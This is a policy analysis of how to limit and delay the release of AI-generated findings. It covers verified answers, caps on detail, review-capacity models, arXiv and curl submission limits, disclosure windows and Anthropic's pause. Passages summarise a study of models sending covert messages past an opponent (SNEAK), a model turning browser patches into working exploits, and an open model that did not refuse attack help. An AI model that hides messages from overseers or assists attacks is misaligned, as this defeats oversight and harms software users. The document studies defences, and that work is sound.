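Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 packages of code. The packages all came from one project, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other software. The work also uncovered errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, some of which had reported that no solution existed when one did. In one test, a checker with its exit commands swapped still passed formal verification, yet it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. Philipp changed the design to prevent this. The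 error would be especially serious in a system that releases one bit and discards the proof, because nobody could inspect the proof afterward.

A sound proof checker can still approve the wrong statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of university course notes, warns that a machine-checked proof may certify a different theorem from the one people meant, because someone has to translate ordinary mathematics into the checker's language. Philipp has a human review each specification but concedes that a wrong one can still get through. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) adds that, even in theory, no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Some individual programs can be proved safe, but those proofs protect a deployed system only under stated conditions, including that the verifier accepts only valid proofs.

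Mechanical checking works best where people can state exactly what they want, as they often can in mathematics and sometimes in software. Sorrel's laboratory has no formal definition of a harmless protein to give to a checker. Discarding the answer also means that a mathematician learns that a theorem is true but not why. A checker may also reject correct answers, which Philipp accepts as a loss of coverage.

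Checking also establishes only that an answer is correct, not that it is safe to release. A more reliable "yes" would help an attacker who asks whether an attack program works.

### Caps on total detail

The remaining reply is to limit the total that one recipient can learn about one subject. If the recipient asks k questions, and question i has a menu of |Lᵢ| answers, the laboratory can require

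log₂|L₁| + log₂|L₂| + … + log₂|Lₖ| ≤ B

where B is the recipient's allowance in bits. Statistical agencies can keep a similar running total, called a privacy budget, when they answer questions about confidential data. With an allowance of 200 bits, a Sorrel customer could make 20 choices from menus of 1,000 enzyme designs. The answers could not spell out a gene of 1,500 bases, which would need 15 times as much. They could still identify one in a public database, so the allowance protects only sequences that the customer can't look up.

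Prose is harder to ration in this way, because a 900-word report would exceed the allowance many times over. The laboratory could make the report vaguer, for example by naming the faulty function and leaving out how to exploit it. *SNEAK* (2026) tested whether language models could write a message that identified a secret to an ally without revealing it to an opponent. Vaguer messages gave away less but also helped the ally less, and none of the models consistently did well at both. Sorrel's task is probably harder, because an attacker who obtains a report may know the software as well as its maintainers do.

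Someone also has to decide which details are dangerous, and counting bits was meant to avoid that judgement. For a new gene, even good judgement about details won't produce a safe partial answer, because a customer who needs the whole sequence needs all 3,000 bits. The laboratory then has to decide whether that customer should have the gene.

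## Can limits on volume keep AI output within what people can check?

Limits on volume can postpone overload by some years, but they leave a queue, so someone has to ration the checking, and they work poorly if each item takes longer and longer to check. Naito's Flow-by-Flow makes the fullest case for them, but nobody has tried what it proposes. Some practical experience comes from arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, and from curl, an open-source tool for transferring data.

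Naito's condition for real checking is that the number of outputs times the review time per item must not exceed the reviewers' available time (V × L ≤ C). It is meant for fields where errors have serious consequences, no mechanical test settles what is correct, a person answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Sorrel's flaw reports fit this description only partly, because a maintainer can often run a test program to see whether a flaw is real.

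Reviewers who run out of time tend to keep approving things but look at each one less closely. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Why hiring falls behind

Call the total review work W, so that W = V × L. Naito assumes that this load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while recruitment adds a fixed number of hours:

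W(t) = W₀(1 + g)ᵗ

C(t) = C₀(1 + at)

Here t is time in years, g is the yearly growth of the load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the starting capacity. Suppose the compression library's maintainers have 20 hours a week for reviewing and receive reports that take 10 hours a week to review. The load grows by 30% a year, and each year new volunteers add three hours to the weekly capacity.

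| Year | Load, hours a week | Capacity, hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 17 | 26 |
| 4 | 29 | 32 |
| 5 | 37 | 35 |
| 10 | 138 | 50 |

The load passes capacity during the fifth year. By the tenth, the maintainers can properly review little more than a third of what arrives.

If nobody joins, the load will fill all the maintainers' available hours after ln(2) / ln(1.3) = 2.6 years, the time a load growing at 30% a year takes to double. Doubling their capacity would delay this by another 2.6 years, as would each later doubling, although each takes twice as many new hours as the last. A permanent 95% cut in the load would delay it by 11.4 years.

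Naito prefers measures that slow growth, but these help less when overload is close. For the maintainers, halving growth to 15% would delay overload by about 2.3 years, slightly less than the 2.6 years gained by doubling their capacity. If they started with eight times the capacity they needed, halving growth would delay overload by seven years, while doubling capacity would still add only 2.6.

Annual growth of 30% is plausible. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, gives arXiv's September submissions as 20,569 in 2024, 26,646 in 2025 and 40,363 in 2026, which is growth of 30% and then 51%. September may overstate the trend, since Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts submissions for the first nine months of 2026 only 30% above the same months of 2025. If submissions grew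 51% a year, doubling the capacity to check them would delay a shortfall by 1.7 years.

More accurate AI would not necessarily reduce reviewers' workload. Reviewers have to work out what kind of claim they are reading, judge it, and then respond, for example by writing a patch. Greater accuracy may make judging faster, but every valid report still needs a response. Greater accuracy may also increase the number of submissions. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

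### Capping hours and capping admissions

An institution can cap the hours its reviewers work or the amount of material it lets into the review queue. Flow-by-Flow uses both caps because they protect against different failures.

Suppose the maintainers never review for more than 20 hours a week, and each week's reports need 24. They give every report the time it needs and carry four hours of work into the next week. Nobody has to skim, but after a year the backlog is 208 hours, and a new report waits more than ten weeks for its turn. In general,

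Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K)

where Q is the backlog in hours, A is the work admitted in a period and K is the cap on review time. If A stays above K on average, the backlog grows without limit. Only a cap on admissions prevents that.

A cap on admissions can't protect the reviewers by itself, though, because it relies on an estimate of how long each item will take. If the maintainers admit five reports expecting each to take four hours, and each takes six, they have 30 hours of work for a 20-hour week. Requiring them to finish everything they admit would push them back to skimming.

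Neither cap removes the excess demand. An institution that starts at full capacity and faces 30% annual growth can admit only about 7% of the material after ten years. Naito accepts this, and argues that openly deciding who has to wait is better than letting review get worse unnoticed.

### Scoring submissions by counting

Flow-by-Flow gives each verified submitter an allowance, then scores each submission to estimate how much work it will cause. The score uses only things that a program can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited references:

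S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × … × max(1, xₙ)^wₙ

Each x is a count divided by the median for past submissions in that field, and each w is a weight. With all weights set to 1, an application at twice the median on all three counts scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An application with ten times the median number of claims and a fifth of the median on the other two counts scores 10, because the formula treats any x below 1 as 1. Without that minimum, it would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and applicants could offset a very long list of claims with a short text.

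Patent offices already charge for some of these features. When the European Patent Office introduced extra fees for claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito combines several counts to make such substitution harder, but expects language models to get better at it, since they can already compress a document to a given length.

Nobody has checked whether the combined score predicts real review time in any field. An institution could test the score against its own records before relying on it. An inaccurate score would send the wrong submissions down the slow route, but it wouldn't overload the reviewers, because their cap is based on the hours they actually work.

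### Waiting in person

Submissions over the allowance or the score threshold need another way in. Naito sets four requirements for it:

- Neither a person nor a program judges the content at this stage.
- Heavier use of the route does not take up more of the reviewers' time.
- Each submission costs a verified person some time. A fee would not do, because one high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people.
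- No single wait, payment or certificate clears more than one submission.

One arrangement that meets all four is to make applicants wait at an office. The applicant shows an identity document, waits, shows it again and receives a single-use code for one submission. The wait is T × k, where T is a base time and k is the larger of 1 and the submission's score divided by the threshold. If T is two hours and k is 8, the applicant waits 16 hours, perhaps over several visits.

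A cooling-off period can run for 100,000 outputs at once, but under Naito's rule 100,000 extra submissions require 100,000 separate waits by real people.

How well a wait deters submissions depends on what each submission is worth. If an applicant's time costs $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60, enough to discourage a speculative filing worth $50. If the wait is twice the base time (k = 2), the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to discourage a filing worth $10,000. A wealthy company can also pay other people to wait.

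Naito concedes that the burden would fall hardest on people with disabilities, people far from an office and applicants in low-income countries. Losing two hours is much harder for some people than for others, even though everyone has the same number of hours in a day. Identity checks also create personal data, and the wait could conflict with the prompt intake of applications that many countries guarantee. Waivers and a maximum wait would help, as would fixing an application's legal date when it arrives, so that inventors do not lose priority while they wait. Even with these changes, Naito does not recommend the waiting scheme, which is meant to prove that the four requirements are compatible.

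The recommendation is for journals and private platforms to start with the score, a cap on review time and limits for each verified person. Public bodies could find even these measures difficult. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right. Opponents challenged it in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009.

### What the simulation found

Naito used a model to compare added supervision (more reviewers, training and tools) with a design that combines a limit per submitter and the score. Naito ran the model 100,000 times, each time with new values for the growth rates and other unknowns, and looked at the first year in which load exceeded capacity.

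| Assumptions | Design lasted longer | Added supervision lasted longer | Median gain from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 91.2% | 1.8% | 3 years |
| Score halves the load at first, and its effect fades to nothing in 5 years | 19.9% | 31.4% | 0 years |
| Score without a limit on submissions | 76.0% | 6.5% | 1 year |
| Limit on submissions without the score | 16.1% | 54.9% | −1 year |
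| Review time per item does not grow | 94.5% | 0.0% | at least 16 years |

The remaining runs were ties. The 91.2% is the share of runs in which the design came out ahead when the inputs were drawn from ranges Naito chose, not the probability that the design would work. No data exist for the two inputs that describe the score's effect. In the main ranges, the score removes 50–95% of the load at first, and this effect takes 5 to 50 years to fade. If it fades within about six years, the design comes out ahead in fewer than half the runs. Naito thinks applicants might learn to beat the score in one or two years.

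The limit on submissions does badly on its own because the model assumes that running the controls leaves less money for reviewers. If the limit takes no money from reviewers, it never does worse than added supervision, and it lasts longer in about 80% of runs for fields where volume grows by 50–100% a year.

The model also makes a different assumption, which favours the design, that total volume stays at or below twice its starting level once the limit takes effect. A limit on each person does not ensure this where anyone may submit, because the number of people can keep growing.

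### arXiv's two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to Xataka, arXiv has 150 to 300 volunteer moderators, so that month's submissions came to roughly 135 to 270 papers per moderator.

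According to the Russian news site The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit, since moderators have to look at those too. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors for a disproportionate amount of the moderators' work. If he is right, a limit per person would restrict the right people, because most scientists would never reach it. But groups can easily get around it, and the blog telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would have different co-authors submit their papers.

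arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, the first month of its limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was another record, 4% above September. The number might have been even higher without the limit, and one month is too little to judge by. If nobody exceeded two papers, at least 21,076 different people submitted. The total can still rise with the number of people because arXiv capped papers per person, which is the weakness in Naito's model.

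SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, limited submissions by subject instead. From November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that this was to ease pressure on moderators and give the server time to write a policy. The ban was quick to introduce, but it excluded good papers on AI along with bad ones, and moderators still had to decide case by case on some social research about AI.

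### curl and the bug reports

Stenberg, who created curl, says people usually estimate that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project had paid people for finding security flaws since April 2019. During 2025 it received more and more worthless reports written with AI, and LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him complaining that some took a long time to disprove.

He first tried to change how people reported. According to LWN, he added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Both failures support Naito's insistence on verified identity. But identity checks can also deter real reports. When curl changed its reporting system in February 2026, a reader commenting on *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) objected to needing an account and vowed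 never to report a flaw that way.

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Its developers thought the rewards had led to abuse, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. In Naito's terms, they lowered the value of a submission instead of raising its cost.

The junk then largely stopped, but the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) described reports from March onwards as more numerous and better. The end of payments may not explain the improvement, because AI tools were getting better at the same time. By late May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg counted more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were long and detailed. So V had grown, L had probably grown too, and better AI had not reduced the load. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of the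 April post, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15–16%, so roughly five in six reports still took up time without revealing one.

In the end, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. He expected reports to pile up and moved the next release back two weeks to make room for them. The closure gave the maintainers a rest, but it only postponed the reports, and flaws found in July could stay open for longer. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would probably remain active during the closure.

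### Limits at the source

arXiv and curl limit what they receive, whereas an egress limit applies to what a system sends. A limit at the receiving end covers every sender, whatever AI model they use, including models that anyone can download. A limit at the source covers only one system.

That matters for setting the number. Five Sorrel reports a week, at four hours each, exactly fill the maintainers' 20 hours. If two other laboratories also send five, the maintainers have 60 hours of work, although every laboratory has kept to its cap. What has to hold is

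V₁L₁ + V₂L₂ + … + VₙLₙ ≤ C

with one term for each sender. Sorrel's laboratory cannot work out its fair share alone, because it doesn't know what the others are sending. The maintainers would have to announce how much they can take, and someone would have to divide it up.

The laboratory has some advantages over arXiv and curl. It knows which reports come from its own system, so nobody can evade its cap by opening new accounts. It can also merge duplicates, test each flaw and attach a proposed patch before sending a report. If that cuts the maintainers' time per report from four hours to two, they can handle ten reports a week instead of five. But this checking takes up the laboratory's staff time, and a laboratory can also run short of reviewers, as has happened with the flaws found by Claude.

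A cap at the source also moves the backlog to the laboratory. If Sorrel finds 50 flaws a week and the laboratory reports five, the laboratory will hold 2,340 unreported flaws after a year, and attackers may find some of them independently. The laboratory therefore has to rank flaws by severity rather than report them in order of discovery. Ranking requires a judgement about content, which Naito's scheme avoids, but it would take up the laboratory's time rather than the maintainers'.

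The unit of the cap also matters. Naito expects people who face a limit on the number of submissions to put more into each one. A laboratory limited to five reports a week, for example, could describe six flaws in each. It would be harder to get around a weekly cap on the hours maintainers spend on the reports, with the maintainers reporting how long earlier ones took.

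## What does a delay before release achieve, and how long should it last?

A delay helps only if something changes before it ends: a reviewer finishes checking, users install a patch, the information goes out of date, or someone reconsiders. It should last until another day of waiting would do more harm than good. For findings made with AI, the useful delay is also limited by how soon others may be able to reproduce them, since models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

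### What can happen during a wait

The simplest purpose of a delay is to allow time for review. While Sorrel's laboratory holds a report for 30 days, an analyst can look for dangerous details that the filter missed. The wait achieves nothing if no analyst is free. Suppose the analysts can check ten reports in 30 days and Sorrel writes 50. Forty reports then go out unchecked on day 30, and a 60-day wait would not help, because Sorrel would have written another 50 by then.

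Defenders can use a delay to prepare if they know about the danger, have a defence to build, and have enough time to put it in place. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries, describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so a delay that ends when the fix is published can end too early.

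Some information loses its value to an attacker even if nobody does anything about it. A stolen password stops working at the next routine change, and a flaw in version 3 of the compression library stops mattering once everyone has moved to version 4. A toxin's sequence, such as the botulinum sequence that its discoverers withheld, does not go out of date, so waiting for it to become harmless would be pointless.

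A delay can also give people time to reconsider. An employee who has just been sacked might ask Sorrel for a way into the company's network, then change their mind by the weekend. The laboratory's officer might regret approving a release, and nobody can recall a report once it is out. The delay won't help in this way if the customer has planned the attack for months, or if Sorrel sends the report on day 30 without asking anyone to confirm.

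These purposes need delays of very different lengths. An angry person may calm down in two days, while a patch may take two months to reach most users. A laboratory that chooses a 30-day delay without first deciding its purpose could easily make it too long for the former and too short for the latter.

### A model of the best waiting time

A small model, which is the author's illustration and not a published result, shows what the length depends on when the purpose is defence. Suppose that releasing a finding today would do harm H. As defences spread, release becomes less harmful, and after a wait of T days the harm is

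H × e^(−T/τ)

where τ (tau) is the number of days it takes for the harm to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Each day of waiting costs c, because honest customers go without the finding. The laboratory wants to make the total as small as possible:

H × e^(−T/τ) + c × T

One more day of waiting reduces the harm by about (H/τ) × e^(−T/τ) and costs c. The reduction gets smaller as time passes, so the laboratory should release the finding when the two are equal, which gives

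T = τ × ln(H / (cτ))

This holds if H is greater than cτ. Otherwise even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

With H = 1,000, τ = 30 days and c = 5 a day, the best wait is about 57 days.

| Wait in days | Harm on release | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 368 | 150 | 518 |
| 57 | 150 | 285 | 435 |
| 90 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

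Any wait between 40 and 80 days brings the total within 10% of the minimum, so the laboratory does not need to release on exactly the best day. But a wait of 200 days is no better than immediate release.

The best wait grows slowly as the danger increases. Doubling H adds τ × ln 2, or about 21 days, and doubling c shortens the wait by the same amount.

As τ increases and defences spread more slowly, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens. It is 30 days when τ is 10 days, 72 days when τ is 60, 43 days when τ is 150, and zero when τ is 200. When defences spread very slowly, each day of waiting adds too little protection to justify the delay.

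Sorrel's protein designs are close to that extreme, but the laboratory should not necessarily publish a dangerous one at once. The formula assumes that the laboratory must eventually release the design. If it may withhold the design permanently, it should also calculate the loss from doing so. Suppose the design would be useful to honest customers for 100 days before something better replaced it. Withholding it permanently would mean a loss of 500, compared with a harm of 1,000 from releasing it. For the software flaw, permanent withholding would also mean a loss of 500, but a 57-day wait would reduce the loss to 435.

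The model also assumes that the laboratory tells the defenders on day 0. If it doesn't, the harm stays at H however long the delay lasts. Nobody has good figures for H or c in a real case, so the formula is more useful for judging whether to lengthen or shorten a delay than for calculating how long it should be.

### Why rediscovery can shorten the wait

While a flaw is kept secret, an attacker who also finds it can use it against people who don't know it exists. Publishing the flaw helps attackers too, but it warns everyone else, and users can at least switch the software off. Every extra day of secrecy therefore risks the worse outcome, an attack that users have had no warning of.

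Let p be the chance per day that a malicious person rediscovers the flaw, something researchers have tried to measure for software. Let D be the extra harm this would do compared with publishing on the same day. The expected cost of a day's wait rises from c to c + pD, so

T = τ × ln(H / ((c + pD)τ))

If D is 2,000, the best wait falls from 57 days to 39 when p is 0.2% a day, and to about nine days when p is 1%. Above roughly 1.4%, the laboratory should publish immediately.

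The risk of rediscovery is a reason to release the details sooner only if D is positive, and it may not be. A lone intruder who quietly breaks into three networks may do less harm than a thousand criminals who read the published details.

### How long does an AI finding stay scarce?

If only the best AI systems can make the finding, the chance of rediscovery will rise when attackers get an equally capable system. That will happen roughly when open-weight models reach the same capability, since attackers can download them.

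In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On an index that combines many tests of ability, the gap was eight points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems a little wider for breaking into computers, which is a narrower skill. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The institute also tested models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly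 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also thinks its tests slightly underrate the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reached a similar result for hacking in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a model six months older.

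| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI took its figures as a sign that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's October estimate offers little support for this, though the two organisations used different tests.

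The hardest findings may stay scarce for longer. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute would not predict whether open models would repeat them. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the most difficult attacks in a joint British and American test. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was far behind the leading American models. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

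These figures don't measure how long a particular finding stays secret. A customer of another laboratory could find Sorrel's memory error tomorrow by pointing an equally strong closed model at the compression library, or the error could stay hidden for years if nobody looks there. The lag is counted from a model's release, so for a finding from an unreleased model, the time left until release adds to the lag.

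The lag does give the laboratory a date after which it can no longer rely on attackers lacking the tools. By then, searching may also be cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Sorrel's 30-day wait and the 57 days in the model both end well before that date. A nine-month hold on a software flaw would probably run past it, and if an attacker secretly rediscovering the flaw is worse than publishing it, the laboratory should warn users before that date.

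There is no such clock for Sorrel's proteins. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about others.

### Fixed, conditional and indefinite holds

A fixed cooling-off period ends on a set date, whether or not anyone is ready. If maintainers patch half of Sorrel's flaws in 20 days and the other half in 80, a fixed wait of 50 days keeps the first half secret for 30 days longer than necessary and reveals the second half 30 days before they are patched. But a fixed date lets everyone plan ahead and prevents arguments about whether the period has ended.

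A delay can also be too short to do much good. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones absurdly short. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Häggström wants development to stop, so he would probably reject 90 days too, but it is fair to ask what anyone can finish in 14 days.

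A conditional hold would release the reports on both groups of Sorrel's flaws at the right time, some on day 20 and the rest on day 80. It suits software better than the model's smooth curve does, because the danger often barely changes while maintainers write the patch, then drops quickly as people install it. But the hold never ends if the volunteers lose interest and never finish a patch.

A conditional hold can also end at the wrong time if the person who judges the condition has a stake in the answer. Anthropic's pause in the general release of new models has this weakness. Amodei's reason for the pause, as quoted by CyberScoop, was that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" more capable models require. Anthropic set that standard and will decide when it has met it. Commercial pressure could lead a company to decide too soon, though without that pressure it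 might never be satisfied.

When a delay is set to end on a condition that may never be met, the usual solution is to add a deadline, like the disclosure windows in Anthropic's policy. A deadline brings back some of the problems of a fixed period, but only in cases where the condition isn't met in time.

An indefinite hold has no end date and no condition for release. It typically fails by continuing after the reason for it has gone, because nobody has to reopen the decision. In the model above, a year of withholding causes a loss of 1,825, nearly twice the harm of releasing the finding on the first day. Meanwhile, other people may rediscover the material, until only the honest customers who asked permission are without it.

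An indefinite hold may be the only defensible choice for a dangerous protein, because nobody can name a condition that would make its release safe. The laboratory could require an officer to justify the hold again every 90 days. These reviews would take some staff time, but they would at least catch cases where the same sequence has since appeared in a public database.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how this indefinite hold became a staged release. OpenAI began releasing larger and larger versions in May and released the full model in November.

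OpenAI staged the release to leave time between versions to study risks and benefits, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's own report on the policy. They found no malicious use of the versions then available, according to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI was also working with several universities to study the likely effects of larger versions.

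By then, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, some of which also chose to release their copies in stages. Two graduate students at Brown University had reproduced it in August, although neither had a background in language modelling. The hold therefore kept the model out of other people's hands for about six of the nine months it lasted.

OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the notice of the final release, acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August. It gave two reasons for keeping to the schedule anyway: to give other developers a complete test case and to help researchers who were learning to detect GPT-2's writing. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little because the work was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

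The harms that OpenAI feared did not appear, which could mean either that the delay worked or that the danger was small from the start. The replications make the second explanation more likely, since they were outside OpenAI's control and apparently did no great damage either. The delay did allow OpenAI to reconsider its decision. It moved from refusing release to allowing it after looking at evidence from weaker versions, which it would not have had in February.

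### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of late 2026 came before the model existed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Press reports disagreed about whether the six weeks applied to training or to release, and the passage shows that they applied to training. The pause in general release is a separate measure with no announced length.

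Anthropic's own staff are to use the six weeks to prepare, by improving the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions, and the security around its weights. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to this work and setting up new computing systems to protect the weights. The delay therefore meets the basic test that someone should be using the time. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January.

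He called six weeks very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimates closed models have over open ones. The delay may also set a company back further than it would have a year earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been the year before.

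That cost limits how long one company will wait on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He asks instead for legislation that would slow every developer. In the model, a competitor's progress raises c, and such a law would lower it.

Critics doubt that the delay can be checked. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month. The post still argues that the company moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, what it calls employee-like access. They might be able to confirm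 the dates if they check them and are free to publish their findings.

Delaying training protects better than delaying outputs in one respect, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist yet. But it also delays every harmless use, so a laboratory would need a very general concern, such as poor security, to justify it.

### Do people reconsider when they have to wait?

A delay can also be meant to give an angry person time to calm down, though neither company used one for that purpose. Evidence on this use comes from American laws that make people wait between buying a gun and collecting it. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* explains that the laws are meant to prevent impulsive suicides and assaults. They also give the police time to find out whether someone is buying for a person who isn't allowed to own a gun. In January 2024,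 six states and the District of Columbia required a wait for every gun, and four more states required one for certain types. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

*Achieving health equity in US suicides*, a narrative review, quotes an estimate that waiting periods for gun purchases reduce gun suicides by 7–11%, or 22 to 35 a year in the average state. These figures imply that the average state has a little over 300 gun suicides a year.

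*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* found smaller and less certain effects. It modelled six classes of gun law together and estimated death rates from the fifth year after each law took effect.

| Deaths | Estimated change with a waiting period | 95% credible interval | Probability of any reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firearm deaths | −5% | −12% to +4% | 86% |
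| Firearm suicides | −2% | −9% to +6% | 71% |
| Firearm homicides | −1% | −13% to +14% | 53% |

The estimated percentage fall in all deaths is larger than the fall in either suicides or homicides, which together make up almost all of them, a sign of how imprecise the estimates are. The homicide estimate provides little evidence of a fall.

*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* warns that states with strict laws also tend to have fewer guns, so a simple comparison between states credits the law with the effect of low ownership. The narrative review cites a finding that states with universal background checks had about 50% fewer gun suicides per capita, while the model of changes after background-check laws took effect puts the fall at 4%. Studies that compare the same states before and after a change are more trustworthy. The evidence on waiting periods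 remains modest. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a statistics paper that uses these laws as an example, cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides.

The most effective waits seem to have lasted two to seven days. If so, a cooling-off period meant to let people reconsider should be much shorter than one meant to allow time to write patches.

Much of the gun evidence does not carry over to AI outputs. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 56% for drowning and 53% for hanging, so delaying access to a gun can save a life even if the person tries another method. Someone who wants to break into a network, however, may find another method that does just as much damage. The wait for a gun also includes a police check, and some of its effect may come from the check rather than from people changing their minds.

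The greatest difference is how long the harmful act takes. A person in crisis can use a gun within minutes of getting it. Making a biological weapon takes far longer than a passing impulse lasts, so a wait of a few days would barely hinder someone who intends to make one. The same wait might stop a sacked employee who wants to attack the company's network in revenge, provided that Sorrel asks on the third day whether the request still stands.

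## What has delayed disclosure of software vulnerabilities shown?

Delaying publication of a software flaw works best with a firm deadline, because makers patch faster when they know publication is coming. But a deadline doesn't add people to write patches, and AI systems now find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. Judging by Anthropic's public counts, most of the flaws it reported early in 2026 probably still had no patch long after its 90-day deadline.

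### Why the wait has a deadline

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell only the maker or tell everyone at once. Google (2010) set out the argument for each. Telling the maker first lets it release a patch before criminals learn the details. Telling everyone lets users protect themselves against an attack that may already be under way, and forces the maker to act quickly. Google noted that there was no consensus on which practice was safer for users.

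A disclosure window is a compromise in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker in private and publishes the details after a set time. Without that deadline, the maker has little reason to rush, because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports from finders to software makers, adopted a 45-day disclosure window in 2000. It publishes when the window ends, whether or not a patch exists, though it allows exceptions.

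In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to test whether disclosing a flaw speeds up patching. Once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising the daily chance of a patch from 2% to 5% would cut the average wait from 50 days to 20.

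The study also found that open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed software, and that makers responded faster to severe flaws. Its data come from the early 2000s and show how publication affects makers, but not how many extra attacks users suffer because of it.

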